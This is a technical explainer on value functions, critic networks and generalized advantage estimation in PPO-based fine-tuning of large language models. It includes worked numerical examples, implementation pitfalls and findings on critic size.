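# Value functions and value loss in actor-critic fine-tuning of large language models

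## What the value function does in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Once it has learned to predict ordinary text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further towards a narrower goal. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring answers. Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor, or policy, is the language model itself. The critic predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will earn. The value function is the true expected reward that the critic estimates, and the value loss measures the critic's prediction error, which training reduces.

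The scores come from either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a complete answer and outputs one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the older recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can check answers automatically instead. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) includes exact-answer matching, unit tests and theorem proving among such checks.

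Either way, the score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. A single number for several thousand tokens doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. Determining each token's contribution is called the credit assignment problem, and the critic partly solves it.

### Prefixes as states, tokens as actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a given state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. For text, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens before token $t$, also called the prefix. The action $a_t$ is token $t$, and the next state is the prefix with that token appended. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) sets up dialogue this way, with the conversation so far as the state. The state and action fully determine the next state, so the only randomness is in which token the policy samples.

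A coarser view treats the whole response as one action. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call their set-up a "bandit environment" because it presents a prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and stops. In a literal bandit, a critic would have nothing to predict between the prompt and the end of the response. But they also applied a penalty at every token and trained a value function, so "bandit" describes how the responses were scored better than it describes the training calculation.

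Write $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ and $T$ for the last token. The return from token $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there on:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

If a final score $R$ is the only reward, every $r_t$ before the last is zero and every $G_t$ equals $R$. Work on robots and games often multiplies later rewards by a discount below 1. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set the discount to 1, and Lambert reports that virtually all later implementations do the same. The score belongs to the whole response, so a discount would give early tokens less credit for no principled reason. But Lambert thinks discounting may matter again for models that take real sequential steps, such as tool calls.

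Three expectations follow, all of them relative to a particular policy $\pi$:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

$V$ is the value: the average return if the policy finishes the response from this prefix. $Q$, the action value, is the same average once the next token is fixed. $A$ is the advantage, which is how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Because appending a token involves no chance, $Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1})$, and so

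$$A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_{T+1}) = 0$$

A verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one makes this very concrete. The expectation of a quantity that is only ever 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1:

$$V(s_t) = 1 \cdot P(R=1 \mid s_t) + 0 \cdot P(R=0 \mid s_t) = P(R=1 \mid s_t)$$

The value of a prefix is then the probability that the policy will solve the problem from that point. If a policy solves an algebra problem half the time, the value at the prompt is 0.5. When it writes the right equation, the value rises to 0.8, and when it then drops a minus sign, the value falls to 0.1. Those two steps have advantages of +0.3 and −0.7. If the final answer is wrong, the advantages of the remaining tokens sum to −0.1. The total is then −0.5, which is the final reward (0) minus the value at the prompt (0.5). The advantages sum to this difference for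 every response because the intermediate values cancel. With exact values, the advantages therefore divide the difference among the tokens that caused it.

### The policy gradient, and why a baseline is free

Training aims to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The difficulty is that $\theta$ affects the return only through the probabilities of sampling different responses. The standard way round this uses the identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of an expectation into an expectation that a program can estimate from samples. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and a token cannot affect rewards that came before it. The result is the policy gradient:

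$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely, and the return scales the step in that direction. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy in any one batch. With a 0/1 reward, a correct answer pushes up the probability of every token in it, including any mistakes that didn't prevent the correct answer, while a wrong answer contributes no gradient.

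Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return reduces the noise. It may be any number that depends on the prefix but not on the token about to come. To see that it leaves the expected gradient alone, average the extra term over the possible next tokens:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

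The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a slightly more general version, in which the baseline can depend on everything sampled before the action.

A toy example shows how subtracting a baseline reduces noise. Suppose a response is a single token, A or B, each with probability one half, and the reward model scores A at 10 and B at 9. The policy has one weight, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, a sample of A gives a gradient of +5 and a sample of B gives −4.5. The average, +0.25, is correct, but half the samples point the wrong way and all of them are far too large. Subtracting the expected score, 9.5, changes the gradient to 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25 for B, so every sample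 now gives the correct gradient. The large part of the score that both tokens shared carried no information about which was better and only amplified the noise.

In the toy case the baseline was the value. The cancellation is rarely as neat in real problems, but the value is still close to the best choice. Schulman and colleagues (2015) note that weighting by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. They also tested a learned value function on simulated robots against a cruder baseline, which averaged the return at each time step and ignored the state. The value function helped at both settings they tried on one task, getting a two-legged robot up off the ground. For language models, the alternative is a different simple baseline, the average score of several responses to the same prompt, so the robot result is limited evidence there.

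The proof does not depend on the accuracy of $b$. If the critic is used only as a baseline, a poor one leaves the average gradient correct but fails to reduce its noise. Bootstrapping replaces rewards that training could have observed with the critic's predictions at later prefixes, so errors in the critic can bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues (2015) consider this bias worse than noise because more samples do not remove it. Their formula, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), has a parameter that controls the amount of bootstrapping.

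### One iteration of PPO

Most actor-critic fine-tuning uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Fine-tuning a language model using PPO with a learned reward requires four networks, typically all language models with different output layers.

| Network | Do its weights change? | What it computes |
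|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | A probability for each possible next token |
| Reference | No | The same probabilities, from a frozen copy of the policy made before reinforcement learning |
| Reward model | No | One score for a finished response |
| Critic | Yes | A predicted return at every prefix |

With a verifier in place of the reward model there are three. One iteration runs as follows.

1. The policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 at a time.
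2. The reward model or verifier scores each finished response, and the reference model computes its own probability for every token in it.
3. The critic reads each response in a single pass and puts out a value at every position.
4. The training code combines rewards and values into an advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ for each token, usually with GAE, and into a value target, the number the critic should have predicted there.
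5. The policy takes a few gradient steps on the advantages, and the critic takes a few towards its targets. The batch is then spent, and the next one comes from the new policy.

The advantages in step 5 must come from the critic as it was before its update. Schulman and colleagues (2015) describe an extreme case in which the critic is updated first and fits the batch so closely that no prediction error remains between one step and the next. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the batch.

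When PPO takes several steps on one batch, the policy after the first step is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO measures the change with the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ and maximises the average of $\min(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t)$, where clip keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. A token with a positive advantage adds no gradient once it is more than 20 per cent likelier than before, and a token with a negative advantage adds none once it is more than 20 per cent less likely. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so a token with a positive advantage that has become less likely still gets the full gradient. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues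 (2017) measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty (one very low score pulled the average below zero). Clipping limits the size of each update, but the sign of $\hat{A}_t$ sets its direction, so if the critic gets the sign wrong, the update moves the token's probability the wrong way.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Clipping keeps the policy near its previous version. It does nothing to stop a slow march, over thousands of iterations, towards text that the reward model overrates. For that there is a second restraint, which sits inside the reward. Ivison and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give the per-token form, with the score on the last token and a penalty on every token:

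$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The log-ratio term lowers the reward for a token that the policy favours more than the reference did, and slightly raises it for a token the policy favours less. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised.

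In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty partly to keep the policy's choices varied and to keep the text within the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty also helped define the task, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. In some runs they adjusted $\beta$ automatically towards a chosen divergence, by at most 2 per cent per update. Zheng and colleagues later found that when the policy was too weakly constrained, under plain PPO, reward scores rose and losses converged smoothly, but human and GPT-4 evaluators saw no matching improvement in the answers. Of the policy constraints they compared, only penalties on KL divergence or on entropy (the spread of the policy's choices) kept training stable for long.

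The penalty changes what the critic predicts. As Lambert points out, the usual target is the return after penalties are deducted, so the value at a prefix is the expected score minus the expected remaining penalties. With a 0/1 verifier, the value can therefore be negative and is no longer exactly the probability of scoring 1. Many reasoning runs with verifiers omit the penalty, so in those runs the value is exactly that probability.

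### How the critic differs from the reward model

The reward model scores a finished answer, regardless of who or what wrote it, while the critic estimates the average score over all the ways the current policy might finish a partial answer. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually language models with an output layer that gives a single number, and Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both initialized the critic with the reward model's weights.

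The correct value of a prefix changes as the policy improves. For example, if a prefix sets up a hard integral correctly, its value might be 0.2 early in training, when the policy gets most completions wrong, and 0.7 a few hundred iterations later, when the policy gets most of them right. A correct final answer scores 1 both times. As Besta and colleagues explain, this is why the reward model stays frozen, which gives the policy a fixed objective, while the critic trains on every new batch to track the changing policy. The critic's estimates are still always a little out of date.

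Even a perfectly accurate critic does not protect against a bad reward model, because it predicts the scores that the reward model will give. If the reward model overrates long, confident answers, an accurate critic will assign a high value to a long, confident prefix.

### Where the method came from

GAE came out of work on simulated walking robots in 2015, and PPO followed two years later with tests on robots and Atari games. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to a language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using a reward model trained on people's choices of the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the fine-tuned model's style to the original's 86 per cent of the time.

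In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, using entirely separate networks for the critic and the policy. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human examples. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to general instructions to produce InstructGPT. People preferred its largest version to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. These win rates measure the combined effect of the human data, reward model and PPO, not the critic's separate contribution.

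Besta and colleagues report that recent reasoning systems often train without a critic, largely to save memory and simplify large runs, though some teams have gone back to PPO-style training because it assigns credit more finely.

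## Building the critic network

Most critics are language models with a different last layer. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, computes a hidden state at every position in a text. This is a list of numbers, often a few thousand, that encodes the text up to and including that token. In a policy, the final layer turns each hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a critic, developers remove that layer and put in a value head, which turns the hidden state $h$ into one number:

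$$V = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ is one more weight. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, classes the value head as regression because it outputs a quantity rather than a choice among tokens. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned, a hidden state has 1,280 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a value head needs only 1,281 weights, compared with about 64 million for the vocabulary layer. Some designs use a larger head. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains agents that act over many turns, puts a layer of 1,024 units between the hidden state and the output.

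The critic can value every prefix in one pass because each position in a transformer attends only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at any point in a finished response is therefore the same as if the text ended there. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs how OpenAI's 2019 code did this. The code joined the prompt to the response, 64 tokens plus 24 in the writing-style tasks, and the critic computed one number for each of the 88 positions. The reward model also produced one number per position, but the code kept only the last.

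### Which hidden state gives which value

The value $V(s_t)$ must come from the hidden state just before token $t$ appears. That is the same hidden state from which the policy computes its probabilities for token $t$. Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?", the policy usually gets it right, and this time it writes "It", "is", "54" and an end marker. A verifier gives 0. With exact values, and assuming the policy never corrects itself after "54", the positions line up like this:

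| Hidden state at | Value it gives | Exact value | Next token | Advantage of that token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | $V(s_1)$ | 0.8 | "It" | 0 |
| "It" | $V(s_2)$ | 0.8 | "is" | 0 |
| "is" | $V(s_3)$ | 0.8 | "54" | −0.8 |
| "54" | $V(s_4)$ | 0 | End marker | 0 |
| End marker | $V(s_5)$, fixed at 0 | 0 | None | None |

Only "54" gets a negative advantage, as it should. If an indexing error makes the code take $V(s_t)$ from the hidden state at token $t$, one position late, the four values become 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the advantages become 0, −0.8, 0 and 0. Training then discourages "is" instead of "54".

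A better critic doesn't fix this. The late hidden state already includes token $t$, so a critic trained at that position learns $Q(s_t,a_t)$, the value once the token is fixed. A baseline may not depend on the token about to come, and this one does. If the code subtracts it from the full return, the average advantage of any token is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_t - Q(s_t,a_t) \mid s_t,a_t] = 0$$

Good and bad tokens both get an advantage of zero on average, so the policy receives only noise. The bug is hard to spot because nothing crashes, and the critic's error may even look slightly lower because the critic has seen one more token. A shift in the other direction moves the blame in the example to the end marker. That shift does less damage when the code uses full returns, because a value from an earlier prefix is still a valid baseline.

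Padding causes similar trouble. Texts in a batch differ in length, so the code fills the gaps with meaningless tokens. The open-source training library verl, for example, pads every prompt on the left to a fixed length, according to its *Config Explanation*. The model has to ignore the padding and number the other tokens as if the padding were absent. In an example from Hugging Face, two padding tokens sit between a one-token prompt and a three-token response, and OpenAI's code numbers the response positions 1, 2 and 3. Counting the padding would make them 3, 4 and 5. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position number, so this change would alter its hidden states and therefore the values.

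Errors can also enter at the end of a response. If the critic outputs 0.3 at the first padding position, and the code uses that as the value after the last token, the last token's advantage is 0.3 too high. GAE sums these terms backwards from the end, so part of the error spreads to earlier tokens. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* explains that the company's training library guards against this by carrying its running totals unchanged across padding and the separators between conversation turns.

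### Sharing a backbone with the policy

The backbone is everything below the head. The value head can either share the policy's backbone with the vocabulary layer or sit on a separate network.

Ziegler and colleagues shared the backbone between the policy and the value function in 2019. Sharing adds almost no computation, since the forward pass that computes the policy's probabilities also produces the hidden states that the value head needs. But the policy loss and the value loss then both change the same weights. If the value loss is the squared error $(V-y)^2$, where $y$ is the value target, its gradient with respect to the hidden state is $2(V-y)\,w$, where $w$ is the value head's weight vector. Early in training, $V$ may be far from $y$ at every position. The resulting large gradients then shift the backbone towards predicting scores, which can damage its ability to write well.

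Stiennon and colleagues kept the policy and value networks separate to stop value updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training". They also compared this setup with a shared network, and the separate networks earned clearly higher reward. However, this was only one comparison, on short summaries. In their main runs, the separate critic also started from the reward model, which a shared backbone can't do, so some of the gap may come from the better start.

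A separate critic of the same size is expensive. *SPPO* puts it simply: *SPPO* (2026) describes the parameter memory as effectively doubled. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives a fuller account, for a model with $P$ parameters and a batch of $T$ tokens. Apart from generating the responses, one PPO step takes about $16PT$ arithmetic operations:

| Operation | Policy | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass over the responses | $2PT$ | $2PT$ |
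| Training update | $6PT$ | $6PT$ |
| Memory while training | $16P$ bytes | $16P$ bytes |

The 16 bytes per parameter cover the weights, their gradients, a higher-precision copy of the weights and the Adam optimiser's running averages. A 4-billion-parameter critic therefore needs 64 GB, plus memory for the intermediate results that training stores. A frozen critic needs only 2 bytes per parameter. In a measured run at that size, updating the critic took 151 seconds of a 582-second step, and updating the policy took 160 seconds. Freezing the critic cut peak memory by 9.4 GB on each GPU.

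The policy and critic can occupy the GPUs at different times. NeMo RL moves the critic to CPU memory between the stages that need it, and *T1* (2026) alternates a 122-billion-parameter policy and an equally large critic on the same GPUs. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) notes that swapping networks this way requires more CPU memory and extra time to move data.

Another way to protect the policy, which needs fewer resources, is to share the backbone but block the value gradient at the hidden state, so that the value loss trains only the head. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a multimodal model to navigate industrial sites, does this because the policy and value losses interfere with each other, particularly while the critic is still adapting to the scale of the returns. *How Much, Then Where* also blocks the gradient. In a baseline in *TRIAGE* (2026), the value loss trains a linear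 head of only a few thousand parameters.

A value head that reads the policy's hidden states is limited to the information they already contain, and policy training shapes them for choosing the next token. The head must also keep adjusting as the policy learns and the hidden states change. Still, these states seem to contain a good deal of information about the expected score. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* fits a small readout to the policy's internal states and reports a higher average score than PPO with a full-size critic on both models tested, although PPO did better in some individual domains. The method also builds each baseline from a second, independent response to the same prompt, so the improvement can't be attributed to the readout alone. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a full-size critic, with the memory it requires, is necessary.

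### How large the critic has to be

A separate critic can be larger or smaller than the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* trained policies ranging from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, and initialised all their critics from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic, and using it would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. Those experiments don't isolate the effect of critic size, because changing the reward model also changes the reward that the policy optimises.

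Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested critic size on mathematics problems with the open Qwen3 models. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, but standard PPO, with a critic as large as the policy, improved it more. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic failed, but a 4-billion-parameter critic worked.

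These results don't establish a safe ratio between policy size and critic size. The 0.6-billion critic helped even though it was about 13 times smaller than its policy, while the 1.7-billion critic failed at about 8 times smaller. The 14-billion runs, where the larger critic failed, used a harder set of training problems and reused each batch four times, so the difficulty of the predictions may matter as much as the ratio.

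To fix this, Liu and colleagues used two small critics and averaged their values. At first this barely helped, because both critics started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same responses. Their predictions were almost the same, so averaging them corrected little. Liu and colleagues then split the responses to each prompt between the critics. Both critics still saw every prompt, but with different answers and rewards, and their predictions diverged. They had also considered splitting the data at random, but the critics could then have seen quite different problems, which risked unstable disagreements. With the split by response, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could train the 14-billion-parameter policy, which a single critic of that size could not.

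Peak memory was about 20 per cent lower than with standard PPO, and each step took around 20 seconds less. At 16 bytes per parameter, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics need about 54 GB, against 224 GB for one 14-billion-parameter critic, but the overall saving is proportionally smaller because the policy and stored intermediate results still use memory. The method needs several responses per prompt to divide between the critics, and 32 worked well.

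The full method beat standard PPO by more than 6 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 per cent with 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies. Not all of this gain is due to the critics, because the method also skips policy updates at the 20 per cent of positions where the critics agree most and changes how training encourages varied output. The separate experiments on size are more informative about the critics. The policy's best score rose steadily with critic size, while adding critics beyond two improved it little, and Liu and colleagues recommend the largest critic that fits in memory. All of their models came from one family, and the maximum response length was 8,192 tokens.

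*HiPER* (2026) argues that a smaller critic should suffice because predicting one number is much simpler than generating text. In its tests on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter policy stayed competitive with a moderately smaller critic; the sizes tested included 1.5 billion parameters. The argument probably holds less well for long proofs, because predicting whether a proof will succeed requires noticing wrong steps, which can take much of the ability needed to write correct ones. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that bigger critics kept helping on mathematics.

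### Starting weights and the new head

A separate critic usually starts as a copy of either the policy's initial weights, typically those of the supervised model, or the reward model. The reward model already has a head trained to output a score, but it was trained on finished answers, so its scores can be less reliable on unfinished ones. When a verifier supplies the reward, there is usually no reward model to copy. The full-size critic in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, for instance, starts from the policy.

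A critic initialized from the policy needs a new value head. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's 2019 code set all of this head's weights $w$ to zero, so the critic first predicts 0 for every prefix and has no effect as a baseline. In a shared network, zero weights also protect the backbone during the first value update, because the value-loss gradient that reaches the backbone is proportional to $w$. That update changes only the head, but later ones can change the backbone too.

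The alternative is to draw the weights at random, and then their scale matters. If the hidden state has $d$ entries of size about 1, and the weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the first predictions have a spread of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. OpenAI's code initialised its reward models with $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which gives a spread of about 1. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has an optional normal initialisation with a default $\sigma$ of 0.2. With 4,096 entries, the spread would be about 13, which is very large if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. Training would have to correct those errors before the critic's predictions were useful.

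### What current libraries do

All three libraries below now treat the critic as a separate model in their standard PPO set-up. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes TRL's interface, and nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* provides the verl example.

| Library | Critic network | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Separate model that the user passes in | The user's choice |
| NeMo RL | Separate model with the policy's architecture and tokenizer | The configuration points to the same model as the policy |
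| verl | Separate model with its own path and mostly the same settings as the policy | The example command names the same model for both |

TRL still includes a class that adds a value head to a language model beside the vocabulary layer, as in the 2019 design. The head starts with random weights by default. The NeMo RL default and the verl example both use the same model for the critic as for the policy, so a user who wants a smaller critic has to change the model setting.

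## Turning rewards and values into advantages

For each response, the training code computes advantages and value targets from the reward at every token and the critic's value at every prefix. $V$ denotes the critic's prediction, and $V^\pi$ denotes the exact value it approximates.

### Per-token rewards

Every token's reward includes the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score for the response. In an example from a Hugging Face post, three response tokens have log ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, and the response scores 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.15, OpenAI's initial setting for its 2019 style tasks, the first two tokens get small bonuses of 0.050 and 0.006, and the last gets 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305. The post omits the penalty's minus sign, so code that copied the formula would reward the policy for drifting away from the reference model.

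The score belongs on the last token of the response. In *Lecture 4* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists a common silent bug in which the code puts the score in the last column of the padded batch instead. For a short response, that column is padding, so the mask removes the score and the policy trains on that response with KL penalties alone.

Responses that never finish need a separate scoring rule. In Hugging Face's reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, the reward model was trained to score a summary only at its end-of-text token, so its output at any other token was meaningless. The reproduction therefore gave any summary without that token a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged overlong summaries.

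### Residuals, advantages and targets

The temporal-difference (TD) residual compares the critic's predictions on either side of a token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_{T+1}) = 0$$

With exact values the residual has the same form as the true advantage. With a trained critic it is only an estimate, so GAE adds the later residuals with shrinking weights, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1:

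$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this sum can be written recursively as $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$, which avoids computing a separate sum for every token. The code starts at the last token, where the advantage equals the residual, and works backwards with one multiplication and one addition per token.

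The value target is the advantage plus the value that the critic gave when the batch was fresh:

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

Lambert stresses that the code must treat these targets as constants. Otherwise the gradient would flow into the targets as well as the predictions.

Take a four-token response that earns a reward of 1, with no KL penalty. The critic assigns the response's prefixes the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7.

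| Token | Value | Residual | Advantage, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Target, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.433 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.351 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the backward pass gives advantages of 0.3, 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.685, −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.685 = 0.351, and 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.351 = 0.433.

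At $\lambda = 1$ every target is 1, whatever the critic predicted, because the intermediate values cancel and leave the observed return. At 0.95 the earlier targets fall short of 1 because the critic's own later predictions make up part of them. The first target is a weighted average of the next three values and the reward:

$$0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.0475 \times 0.3 + 0.0451 \times 0.7 + 0.8574 \times 1 = 0.933$$

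Schulman and colleagues derived GAE from averages of this kind in their 2015 paper. One estimate uses one step of reward and then the critic's value, another uses two steps, and so on to the end of the episode. At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step estimate remains, so the four targets are the next values, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, and the reward, 1.

If every token also carries a KL penalty of 0.02 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the policy makes each token about one and a half times as likely as the reference does.

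| Token | Reward | Return | Residual | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.94 | −0.32 | 0.34 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The returns are also the $\lambda = 1$ targets, so the critic's predictions include future penalties. Even if the policy were certain to score 1, the value at the prompt would be 0.92 after penalties. At the same penalty per token, the penalties for a 1,000-token response would total 20, and the critic would mostly be predicting the response's length.

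### What lambda trades away

At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $G_t - V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline. Its errors can't bias the gradient estimate, but the estimate is noisy.

The second token in the example shows how noisy the estimate can be. If the critic's values are exact, the token cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, so its true advantage is −0.3. It gets +0.4 because this particular response recovered. If the policy finished the response many times from that point, 30 per cent of the attempts would succeed and give the token +0.4, and the rest would fail and give it −0.6. The average is the correct −0.3, but the successful attempts give the wrong sign. With $\lambda = 0$ the token would get −0.3 every time. With $\lambda = 0.95$ it still gets +0.351 in this response, and the sign changes only when $\lambda$ falls below about 0.54.

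So a low $\lambda$ looks very attractive if the critic is exact, which it never is. Let $e(s) = V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's error, with no error after the last token. Substituting this into the GAE sum and averaging over how the response might continue gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}_t \mid s_t,a_t] = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1} e(s_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t,a_t\Big]$$

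The error at the current prefix, $e(s_t)$, doesn't depend on the next token, so it drops out of the average gradient like any other baseline. Errors at later prefixes depend on that token because it affects which prefixes follow. They are guaranteed to drop out only if $\lambda = 1$ or the critic is exact.

Even a uniform error in the critic biases response length. If the critic overestimates the value of every prefix by $c$, the error terms in the advantage add up to $-c\lambda^{T-t}$. This penalty shrinks as the end of the response gets further away, so training favours tokens that lead to longer responses. A critic that uniformly underestimates values favours shorter ones.

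On simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues found $\lambda = 0$ too biased to work well, and usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99. GAE reaches roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps ahead, or 20 steps at $\lambda = 0.95$. But their robots received a reward at nearly every step, whereas a language model often gets one score at the end of its response, possibly thousands of tokens away.

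A larger batch reduces the noise but leaves the bias alone. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this through the angle between a batch's gradient and the true policy gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine of that angle is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is now the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach. Bootstrapping usually lowers $\nu$, which helps small batches, but it also lowers $c$. They measured both on a simulated running robot, using about two million episodes to estimate the true gradient. Heavy bootstrapping lost more and more alignment as training went on, and light bootstrapping lost less.

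Their language-model runs fit this account. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO fell behind a critic-free method once batches reached 1,024 responses, while the less bootstrapped versions matched it. However, light bootstrapping may be little better than none. On the robot tasks, $\lambda = 1$, which uses no bootstrapping, scored within 0.004 of the lightest bootstrapping setting at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1.

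### Whether any value function will do

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that an arbitrary value function can go into the policy gradient without adding bias, which seems to conflict with all this. They make this argument to justify using one $\lambda$ to train the critic and another to compute the policy's advantages in their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They used VC-PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write long chains of thought, meaning extended reasoning before an answer.

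The derivation rewrites GAE as a weighted average of multi-step returns minus $V(s_t)$, then deletes $V(s_t)$, which is valid because it is a baseline. But every multi-step return that stops before the end of the response has a critic prediction, $V(s_{t+k})$, as its last term, and these predictions remain in the final formula. The conclusion therefore holds only when $\lambda = 1$, which gives them zero weight, or when the values are exact.

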